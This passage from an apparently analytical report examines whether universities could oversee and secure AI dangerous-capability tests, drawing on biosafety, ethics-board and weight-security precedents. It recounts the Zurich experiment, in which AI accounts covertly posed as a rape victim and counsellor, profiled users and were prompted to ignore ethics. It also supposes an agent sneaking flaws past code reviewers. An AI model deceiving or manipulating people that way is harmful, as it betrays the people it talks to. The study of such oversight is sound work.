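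Their reasons, according to the incident report released by the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2023), were that the ferrets were back in their filtered cages, the team had just disinfected the equipment, and the air left inside the trainee's hood had already passed through a filter. The laboratory told NIAID about the incident within days and sent a written summary on 19 December. After further discussions, the university filed a formal report on 10 February 2020, nine weeks after the event. NIH replied in March that the university's actions "appear appropriate".

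The two officials were probably right about the danger, but the way they reached their decision is less reassuring. NIH's rule covers both potential and actual exposures, and university employees decided for themselves, with advice from the university's medical providers, that the incident was neither. The IBC, which had approved the experiment, did not hear about the incident until 5 February, eight weeks later.

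### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about why the Omicron variant of the Covid virus tended to cause milder illness. They had made a hybrid virus with Omicron's spike protein and the rest of the original strain, and given it to mice that are very sensitive to Covid. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while Omicron killed none. In earlier research, the original strain had killed all the mice infected with it.

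The *Daily Mail* presented the hybrid as a new killer strain. The next day Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, said the university should have discussed the work with the agency beforehand. According to *Popular Science*, she said that neither the original grant application nor the team's progress reports had made the experiment clear. The funder therefore had no chance to assess the hybrid until the team had made and tested it.

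The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH, because it had paid for the experiments itself and the hybrid had not gained any function. The paper acknowledged five NIH grants. Two had paid for shared equipment and the scientists had cited the other three by mistake, according to Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*. The team's director was less definite about the rules, saying "It is a murky world," as quoted in Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

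Boston's public health commission and the university's institutional biosafety committee had both approved the work. The city requires the commission to approve all research in level 3 and level 4 laboratories, and the university publishes the committee's minutes, which few others did at the time. But CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review* reports that the protocol the commission approved dated from March 2020. Omicron appeared well over a year later. Either the protocol was broad enough to cover variants that did not yet exist, or somebody amended it afterwards.

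Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) interviewed the virologist Jesse Bloom, who didn't consider the risk particularly high because the virus circulating among people had already evolved far beyond the strains in the experiment. Syra Madad, a member of the federal advisory board, thought the proposal met the criteria for a special federal review. They may both be right, since an experiment that deserves a review can still pass it.

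The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, had interpreted the rules at least as generously as the university had. FDA scientists had published a similar experiment the month before. The FDA argued that the special review did not apply because its scientists wanted to understand the virus and did not intend to make it more potent. Some independent experts rejected this argument, since good intentions do not make a virus less dangerous.

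### What records requests and surveys have found

These cases involve a few famous laboratories. Evidence about ordinary committees is thinner, and much of it is old.

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond wrote to 390 institutional biosafety committees and asked for their minutes, which NIH guidelines require them to provide. Many universities refused, and some seemed to have no active committee. Hammond recalls that Utah State University, a centre of research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

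A group of researchers surveyed hundreds of institutional biosafety committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied were not training their members, and many were approving research without input from the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. These figures probably understate the problem, because institutions with inactive committees are unlikely to respond to the survey.

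NIH did sometimes intervene. In 2007 or soon afterwards, it found that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the members reassess all the relevant research on campus. Adelman, who later chaired the reformed committee, says that scientists there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Adelman was seeking tenure while chair, and so had to tell senior colleagues that their work was not good enough while senior colleagues were deciding whether to grant it.

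In October 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent them along with an invitation, and a fifth had them ready after almost five months. The three meetings the reporter observed were better than this response suggests. Committee members asked practical questions, and a community member at Columbia asked how a laboratory that planned to study both the SARS and MERS viruses would keep them from mixing.

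The committees have since become easier to check. NIH now expects institutions to post the minutes of all meetings from June 2025 onwards on a public website, and it publishes the membership of every registered committee. Repeating the old surveys with these records could show whether the committees have improved.

The most recent official review, by GAO, covered the federal health agencies but not university committees. It found that the agencies had adequate procedures for judging risk but told the public too little about the results. For example, NIH told GAO that it supported some 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year on the agents covered by the dual-use rules, but it did not publish that figure. GAO also repeated an old recommendation that a single federal body should assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories. As of December 2025, the government had not acted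 on it.

### How much of this was the universities' fault?

The simplest defence of the universities is that no one has proved that their research caused the feared disaster. GAO's literature review found no outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of GAO's eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research caused the Covid pandemic, but the others did not go that far. The accident records that The Intercept obtained, which cover pathogen research more generally, include some human infections.

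A clean record over a couple of decades counts for something, but less than it seems to. High-risk experiments are few, and a pandemic would be rare even if precautions were poor, so such a record is compatible with a risk that most people would reject. The record also consists largely of what institutions chose to report. Wisconsin's two accidents in 2013 would have been relevant to the national debate about this research, but the public did not learn of one for 18 months and of the other for years.

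A better defence is that the rules were too vague for any committee to apply consistently. Gillum and Vogel (2022), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, point out that each institution has to interpret federal policy for itself, with no standard review procedure and no agreed definition of a biosafety officer's job. The work is often badly paid, and universities cannot charge biosafety staff to federal grants. The defence is convincing in Boston's case, because the guidance did not make clear what scientists had to disclose once they had their grant. It also applies to the bare ankles at Wisconsin, because federal inspectors had recently visited the laboratory and apparently raised no objection. But it does not excuse the quarantine plan, because NIH's guidelines specified what to do with somebody who had inhaled the virus.

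Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers who has served on its institutional biosafety committee for 20 years, thinks that committee works well but objects to the conflict of interest in letting the institution that wants to do the research also judge whether it is safe. The biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson replies that institutions have good reason to be careful, because a weak programme can get them into trouble. Johnson is probably right about everyday accidents, since they hurt the university's own staff. But if an accident started an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be elsewhere, and the university's self-interest would protect them much less.

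Hiring a company to run the committee does not remove the conflict of interest, because a company known for refusing approval could lose customers. By 2022, three companies were running more than 1,000 IBCs, mostly for biotechnology firms and clinics. One of them, Advarra, says a reputation for rubber-stamping would hurt it more.

Universities' record is therefore mixed. Committees that meet and have competent staff seem reasonably good at checking gloves, cages and training. They have been much worse at recognizing when an experiment needs review beyond the university. In both the bird flu and Boston cases, that wider review started only after researchers had made the virus.

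### From the funding pause to the ban

The government has tried several times to catch such experiments earlier. In October 2014 it stopped funding work that it expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Another policy from that year covered dual-use research, whose results could be used for both good and harm. It required institutions working with any of 15 listed agents and toxins to set up a review entity, which could be their IBC.

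The pause ended in 2017, when the health department introduced a framework called P3CO. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen to a review group in the department. The group reviewed only four projects in the framework's lifetime, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the office that coordinated the process. It approved, with changes, two projects that the pause had interrupted, and rejected the riskiest parts of the other two. Kawaoka's bird flu work was one of the approved projects, and the government did not announce the decision.

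Four projects referred for review is a suspiciously small number. When only three had been referred, the *Washington Post* searched NIH's grant database and found eight projects that seemed to qualify. The weak point was the referral process, since the review group could be strict with the proposals it received.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines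 or drugs, or bringing back an extinct one.

Borderline projects, which could have such an outcome, go to a new independent review body. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, and the government can fund only work that falls outside the ban. Scientists who realise their research may fall under the ban must stop at once and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

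Parts of the policy seem designed with past cases in mind. Universities that take federal life sciences money must now check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and tell the government every year about dangerous or borderline projects with other funding. Boston University's argument that it had used its own money would no longer be enough to exempt its work. The new body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not dangerous, a kind of check that NIH never made on IBCs.

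But the scientist still makes the first judgment, then writes the risk assessment with a local committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If neither the scientist nor the committee recognises that a project is dangerous, the independent body may never see it, just as the P3CO group didn't see most of the projects the *Post* identified.

The definitions are not much clearer than before. A project counts as borderline if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts will disagree about what that means. The policy also contradicts itself. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. One passage requires the new local committee only at institutions whose research could become dangerous, while another requires it at every institution with federal life sciences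 funding. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the wording will cause confusion. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that a broad ban will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

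### What the agencies have issued since

Eight days after the policy came out, NIH told researchers that projects it had already flagged would stay on hold until it had detailed rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance by mid-November, 120 days after the policy, and the independent body by 18 October, 90 days after it. In early December, ASPR's page still referred to that body in the future tense and gave no members or start date, though it said a federally funded research and development centre would run the reviews. Such centres work for the government under outside management, so the reviewers will be somewhat separate from the agencies that award the grants.

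In August 2026, NIH also proposed replacing the guidelines that created the IBCs. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight from engineered genetic material to nearly everything in a biomedical laboratory that could make people ill. The new rules would cover all such research at any institution with NIH funding, even if the research itself is funded by someone else. NIH (2026) summarizes the main changes.

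| | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with engineered genetic material | Adds natural organisms that cause human disease, toxins and prions; drops genetically modified plants |
| Incidents in level 3 and 4 laboratories | Institutions immediately report actual and potential exposures | Institutions report every incident |
| Public access to incident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | Institutions post all reports online, including minor ones |
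| Lower-risk experiments | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve certain types |
| Permission to lower containment | NIH decides every case | NIH decides initial requests for the two most dangerous groups of organisms; committees decide the others |

The reporting rule would have settled the argument about the loose air hose. Any incident in a level 3 laboratory would be reported to NIH, so two university officials would no longer have to decide whether an incident was a potential exposure. Public reports should also help other laboratories learn from such incidents.

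The committees will need more staff to handle the extra work, though, and the existing staff are already stretched. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, supports a stronger role for IBCs and proper careers for the people who run them. Before the draft appeared, it also urged NIH to check the new policy for conflicts with existing rules. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication.

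### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

Many of the weaknesses in this record would carry over to AI testing. A university committee would still depend on the testers to tell it what was dangerous about their plans, and it would still have colleagues to please and grants to protect. Publication would be a problem too, because approving an experiment does not settle what should happen to the results. This issue arose with the bird flu papers in 2012 and again with the release of the Stanford-led team's hacking agent in 2025.

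Reviewing AI tests in time would be harder than reviewing biology experiments. The committees at Wisconsin and Stony Brook meet about once a month, whereas some outside evaluators have had a week to test a new model. A university could solve this with a standing approval that covers future models. But that approval would apply to models whose abilities the committee had not seen, much as a protocol from March 2020 later covered a hybrid of Omicron.

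Gain-of-function research and AI testing differ in where the hazard comes from. Kawaoka and Fouchier made viruses that, as far as anyone knows, did not exist before. If a committee had stopped them, the world would have had two fewer dangerous viruses. Most AI tests measure a hazard that a company has already created. If a university refuses to test a model, the company can still release it, and everyone knows less about what it can do. A committee that refuses a test out of caution may therefore make people less safe, which is much less likely in gain-of-function research.

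Some AI tests do create something new, however. Testers may train a model further to bring out a dangerous skill, build a better hacking agent around the model or discover unknown software flaws. These tests resemble the bird flu experiments and deserve a similar review before they start. A reviewer could identify them by asking what each test would produce. A virology question set produces a score and some transcripts, which the testers can lock away, while a successful search for unknown flaws may produce a working attack.

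Existing biosafety committees would see very few of these tests. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which beginners assemble DNA and produce a virus, would normally go to the university's biosafety committee if the university received NIH funding. The committee would check the cells and the virus, but judging the AI model would not be part of its job. Question sets and hacking tests would not go to the committee. The July 2026 policy exempts purely computational research from its ban, even if the research designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It leaves a government working group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

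A university would therefore need a different committee for AI tests. An IBC can look up the risk group of a known organism and start from the containment level that goes with it, but the AI committee could not look up the danger of a new model, because the purpose of the test is to find out. It would have to choose its precautions before it knew the result, and the safe choice would be to prepare for a model considerably more capable than the last one.

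## Would university ethics boards catch the risks of AI tests?

Universities also have ethics boards, which review research on people. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in many other countries. They already review some AI tests, so a university might hope its board would notice dangers that an IBC is not set up to detect.

American ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), owe much of their power to the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. For 40 years, government doctors watched the disease progress in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. The public found out in 1972. Under the federal rules that followed, now known as the Common Rule, an IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse permission, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal.

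### What the rules leave out

An institutional review board protects the people whom researchers study. It checks that the risks to them are as small as possible and worth taking, and usually that they know what they are agreeing to. Effects on everyone else are mostly outside its responsibility. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it assesses the risks. The rule gives the effect of research on public policy as an example.

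There is a good case for this limit, because without it a board could block a study of policing or abortion if its members disliked where the findings might lead. But under the same paragraph, boards weigh the risks to participants against the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. A board can therefore credit a study for producing useful results, but cannot hold it against the study that criminals will also find them useful.

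Review of an AI test therefore depends on whether the test studies people, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

| Test | Is anyone being studied? | A risk the board would probably not weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Virology question set | Not when a model answers it; possibly when experts take it for comparison | The model's answers help someone make a pathogen |
| Hacking test on a cyber range | No | The model breaks out, or finds an attack that works elsewhere |
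| Hacking test on a live network | Yes, if human professionals compete against the model | Someone misuses the hacking agent after its release |
| Laboratory uplift study | Yes | A participant misuses what they learned |
| Persuasion experiment | Yes | Someone uses the transcripts to train a more persuasive model |

A laboratory trial like Active Site's clearly counts as research on people. A board would ask whether the beginners might hurt themselves and whether they understood the risks. It would have less reason to ask whether a participant might misuse the training, because the participant would be the source of the danger rather than the person at risk.

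*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), a paper from Stanford University, notes that many institutional review boards decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects. A test in which a model attacks a simulated network has no human participants, so it is the kind of test a board is least likely to see, even though it most needs containment.

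Ethics boards should be best at catching risks in persuasion experiments, because the main risks fall on the participants. A project that went through an ethics committee at the University of Zurich is a discouraging example.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a point called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers secretly joined these discussions with accounts run by AI to find out how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory.

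According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View*, the team first removed posts that a model could not answer without information about events after 2023, then randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised one, another model first used the author's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model that the team had trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

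For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The account then waited at least ten minutes before posting it, presumably to look human. The researchers read every comment before it went up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a total of 1,783 comments.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time. The draft compares these results with thresholds that some experts associate with existential risk from AI, so the researchers evidently thought of the work as a dangerous-capability test.

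The figures are less solid than they look. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. A delta also shows only that an argument persuaded someone at the time, and the team did not check whether the change of mind lasted. There is little sign that profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, helped. The 95% confidence intervals for the personalised and generic replies, 13% to 25% and 12% to 23%, overlap almost completely.

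The forum's moderators learned of the study only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. They told members in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and added "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

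The moderators complained to the university before they went public. The ethics committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The committee had no legal power to stop publication. After the moderators' post in late April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised and promised never to use the data again, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

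### The researchers' defence

The team argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Real manipulators do not ask for consent, so an experiment with consenting subjects cannot show how well they would succeed. In replies to Reddit users, quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers also pointed out that their accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day on a forum that averages 7,000. They had chosen a forum where people ask for counterarguments, and they said none of the comments supported harmful positions.

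The scientific part of this defence is a serious argument. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the *Post* that deception can be justified when research has high social value. But researchers can hide their exact method from participants without hiding the whole experiment. Velez and colleagues, for example, studied covert persuasion with participants who had agreed to take part.

The moderators pointed to another alternative, in which OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything. This method deceives no one, but it cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were also willing to help researchers who asked first. They would have refused this study,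 though, because the forum bans undisclosed AI.

Human review of the comments is the weakest part of the defence, because it should have stopped the rape victim's story. A researcher read the story, knew it was invented and let it go out to people who might have had the same experience.

### Advice that nobody had to follow

The university's ethics committee anticipated much of this. In April 2024 it reviewed a four-study project on reducing political polarisation. It told the researchers that the chatbot study was "exceptionally challenging" and that they should justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers broke the platform's rules and told participants nothing until the experiment was over.

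The researchers could ignore the ethics committee's advice because, according to the University of Zurich, its assessments are not legally binding. Swiss law requires a cantonal committee to approve research on disease and the human body, but an experiment on opinions goes to the faculty's own committee. Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the faculty committee gives an opinion when a project leader asks for one. Most of its members are professors from the same faculty. It can attach conditions to a favourable opinion.

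Even so, the researchers' draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. But the university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. A favourable opinion is valid for up to four years. This one seems to have still been valid after the lead researcher left, leaving the forum with an approved experiment that no institution would take responsibility for.

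According to the moderators, the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, but the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting it. The rules may not clearly have required a second review. They call for one when a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a possible "yes". Because the study was covert, the answer on whether people would take part without knowing it would already have been "yes", and the checklist has no question about inferring personal details from what people have written.

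In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, considers whether a committee with real power would have stopped the experiment. Hurst would have accepted research without prior consent only if the risk was low, no other method would work, the knowledge was worth it, and the team told participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. American boards apply broadly similar tests. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, which would have ended the project. But Hurst admits that a committee might not have foreseen an AI that pretended to be a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Boards face this problem with AI experiments in general, because the model generates its text after the review is finished.

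### What Zurich changed

After the affair, the University of Zurich promised stricter reviews. Its *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), which researchers fill in themselves, improves on the earlier paperwork in one respect. It now includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. According to the notes, researchers need not obey every local rule, but must weigh and justify any departure.

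In another respect, the 2026 checklist is weaker than the Ethikkommission's 2022 *Checkliste*, which appears to be its predecessor. The 2022 version required researchers who answered "yes" to any of the main questions to apply to the committee, while the 2026 version only recommends it.

The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, still allows one application to cover several studies that the researchers have not yet fully planned. The moderators had singled out this arrangement as open to abuse. Researchers also still decide for themselves whether a later change needs another review. They have some reason to want this flexibility, since the committee meets only about every two months and a new model can appear at any time.

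Under the guide, researchers who collect data covertly must then get participants' written consent before using it, which would have been hard for the Reddit team. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) permits deception only if the expected benefits outweigh it and no other method would work, but it also asks applicants to leave out detailed descriptions of the science and cover only how they will treat participants. A committee that follows both pieces of advice has to judge whether deception is scientifically necessary without seeing much of the science.

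### The flawed patches from Minnesota

An American case went wrong for a different reason. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether an attacker could sneak security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. In 2020 they used false names to send a few small patches to Linux's maintainers, the developers who check every change that outsiders propose. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a more serious one.

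In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), Wu and Lu say they warned the maintainers before anyone could add the bad code to Linux. They also report that the university's IRB reviewed the experiment, decided it was not research on human subjects and issued an exemption letter. They had not asked the board before they started because they did not consider it human research either.

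The board's decision was defensible under the rules. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher collects information, and Wu and Lu said they were studying the review process, not the people who carried it out. The maintainers disagreed, because they had spent time on fake repairs without consenting to it. In April 2021, after receiving more dubious patches from the same research group, the Linux developers stopped accepting contributions from the whole university and began rechecking its earlier ones. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper.

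Zurich's committee recognised the problem but could not enforce its advice. Minnesota's board decided that it had nothing to review, although it had the power to intervene. Minnesota's mistake would be easier to repeat with AI. Suppose that testers let an agent submit code to real software projects to see whether it could get a hidden flaw past the reviewers. A board might exempt that test too, because it would not study the reviewers as individuals. The people who rely on the software would have the most to lose, but they would not count as subjects under any reading of the rule.

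### Reviewing harm to society

One remedy is to remove the clause about long-range effects. PRIM&R's *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a blog post from a professional body for people who work in research ethics, suggests that it may be time to revisit the framework because of AI. But removing the clause would not affect a cyber-range test, which would still have no human subjects, and would let boards reject politically awkward research. Board members also usually know little about hacking or pathogens.

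Stanford has tried a separate review instead. Since 2020, researchers who apply for a grant from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to go through an Ethics and Society Review, in which they describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. HAI does not release the money until the panel is satisfied, which gives applicants a reason to cooperate that the Zurich researchers lacked.

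The review covered 41 proposals in its first year. According to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, the panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, and the researchers who praised it might need to pass it again to get their next grant. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, so it is hard to tell whether it prevented any harm. The process had been running for about five years when Stanford HAI (2024) described its experience to the National Science Foundation, a federal funder. Following up on the early projects would now be more useful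 than another survey.

The review also misses projects funded elsewhere. Lin and colleagues' Stanford-led hacking test, for example, apparently went only to an ordinary ethics board. For dangerous-capability testing, a university could tie review to access instead of funding. A panel would have to approve the plan before anyone got a model without its safeguards or time on the secure computers. That would cover tests with no participants and apply regardless of who funded the work.

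Uplift studies need some extra rules, and recent guidance has focused on method. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to run a secure register, where independent experts would review each study's design before it starts and keep sensitive protocols out of public view. The review is meant to improve the statistics, but the same experts could also ask what the participants will learn and who will see the results.

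As their main ethical safeguard, Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing dangerous tasks with harmless ones that require similar skills. In one of their examples, people plan how to make a benign protein from mail-order materials instead of how to acquire dangerous biological materials. This protects everybody, but it helps only if success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. The looser of their two suggested standards is a correlation of 0.25, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. Measuring that correlation directly would require running some of the dangerous experiments that the substitutes are supposed to replace, and an ethics panel would have to decide whether that was ever acceptable.

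### Do other evaluators have anything better?

The Common Rule applies to research on people that a federal agency conducts or funds. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which has adopted the rule, so it would need a review for an uplift study, which involves human participants, but not for a test on a cyber range. In most states, an AI company or private evaluator can run self-funded experiments on people without review by any board. Some pay a commercial board to review them. Advarra, which runs biosafety committees for other institutions, also sells these reviews.

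The gap matters because companies do much of this research. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, and AI companies produced eight of them. Four of the nine don't report a sample size, and data is available for only one. Outsiders can hardly judge how a company treated its participants if they don't know how many there were.

A company's experiment may escape ethics review even when a university is its partner. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered people's news feeds to see whether this would affect the mood of their posts. Cornell researchers worked with the company on the study, but Cornell's IRB decided that it did not need to review it because Facebook had carried out the experiment. A university that tests models with a company could make the same argument, and it should commit in advance not to.

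Formal review doesn't guarantee better behaviour. OpenAI treated r/changemyview better by testing on archived discussions than the academics did with their experiment, which an ethics committee had reviewed. But the forum's moderators could complain to the university and quote an approval number, and the university investigated and explained itself, however unsatisfactorily. Someone with a grievance against a private evaluator may find no equivalent office, which gives universities an advantage for studies of people.

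The advantage disappears when a test has no human participants. If a university planning a test like UK AISI's Zero Energy sent its IRB a full account of the model, the network and the missing safeguards, the board would most likely reply that the project did not need its approval.

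## Can a university keep models, test materials and results secure?

A university that ran such a test would also have to protect the test materials, the results and the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make the model work.

### What a tester holds

Companies guard weights closely because anyone who has them can run the model without filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, whereas a thief could run a stolen copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

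A university seldom needs its own copy of a model's weights, because testers can use the model on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can work even for white-box access, the deepest level of access.

The security a campus needs depends on the level of access. A stolen password is much more dangerous if it gives white-box access, because in extreme cases a skilled user might be able to reconstruct the model's weights. The company can limit the damage with accounts that expire on an agreed date, logs of what each tester does and permissions limited to what the job requires. These measures should cost the university little.

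Open models are an exception. Anyone can download their weights, so RAND sees no value in securing copies of them. But a team might train an open model further on virology papers to find out how dangerous it could become. The new weights would exist only on the university's computers, and the university would have to guard or destroy them without a company's help.

Test materials and results are harder to protect than weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice and stop. A question set, a transcript or a working attack fits in an email. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers a similar problem, protecting the know-how used to build better models, and notes that someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation or pick it up from a screen. The most dangerous result of a test may also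 be a single sentence about which method worked.

Leaving the weights with the company therefore removes the largest risk, but the university still has to protect what is easiest to steal.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. It then estimated which attackers could carry out each one and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND wrote for AI companies and did not assess universities, so the last column is an inference from the measures RAND lists.

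| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures | Could a campus meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training | Yes |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available | Probably, in a well-run department |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A programme against insider threats, tightly restricted access, constant attempts to break in as a test, two independent layers of security | Only in a separate facility with its own rules |
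| 4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, a ban on unauthorised devices, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers | Very unlikely |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers | No |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is the important one for a university because level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A campus has unusually many insiders, including students, visitors and temporary researchers, and many of them leave within a year or two.

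Meeting Level 4 would fundamentally change a university. RAND's measures include vetting people in positions of influence, who at a university could include donors and trustees. They also include putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals. A university exists to teach and publish, so it could not put leak prevention first across the whole institution, though it might in one building.

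RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in mid-2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, begins to turn that level into detailed requirements, but its publication does not mean anyone has met them.

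The list of measures is probably out of date, too. RAND based it on what attackers could do in 2024, before AI agents could break into a network like Zero Energy. Some attackers in a low class may now be able to do what only a higher class could do then.

RAND does not prescribe a security level for each asset, so a host has to decide who would want what it holds. Level 2 may be enough for a question set that models have already mastered. Level 3 is too low for unpublished flaws that the Russian and North Korean governments would pay for, because it is defined as protection against criminals and insiders but not states.

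### Breaches at universities

In a British government survey from late 2025, 48 of 49 higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of businesses (DSIT, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 2026). This comparison makes universities look worse than they are, because phishing emails count as attacks even if nobody falls for them, and most British businesses are tiny.

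The details are more worrying. DSIT combined universities with further education colleges, which gave it 77 institutions that had noticed an incident.

| Reported by organisations that had noticed an incident | Universities and colleges | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff got into files or networks without authorisation | 29% | 2% |
| Students did | 23% | Not applicable |
| Outsiders did | 17% | 2% |
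| Viruses, spyware or other malware, excluding ransomware | 51% | 16% |
| Ransomware | 14% | 3% |
| Some harm to their systems | 49% | 19% |

The samples are small, and the margin of error for universities alone is as much as 11.9 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The widest relative gap is for insider threats, which separate level 3 from level 2. Universities may also be better at noticing intruders, which would inflate their figures because the survey counts only detected incidents.

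The number of people and semi-independent departments that a university has to serve seems a likelier main cause than neglect. All 49 higher education institutions had a board member or senior manager responsible for cybersecurity, and 45% had acted on all ten steps the government recommends, compared with 30% of large businesses. One institution told DSIT's interviewers that it had removed about 150,000 long-unused alumni accounts after attackers exploited a few. Money is also short, and an interviewee at another institution had seen their team shrink from five people to one.

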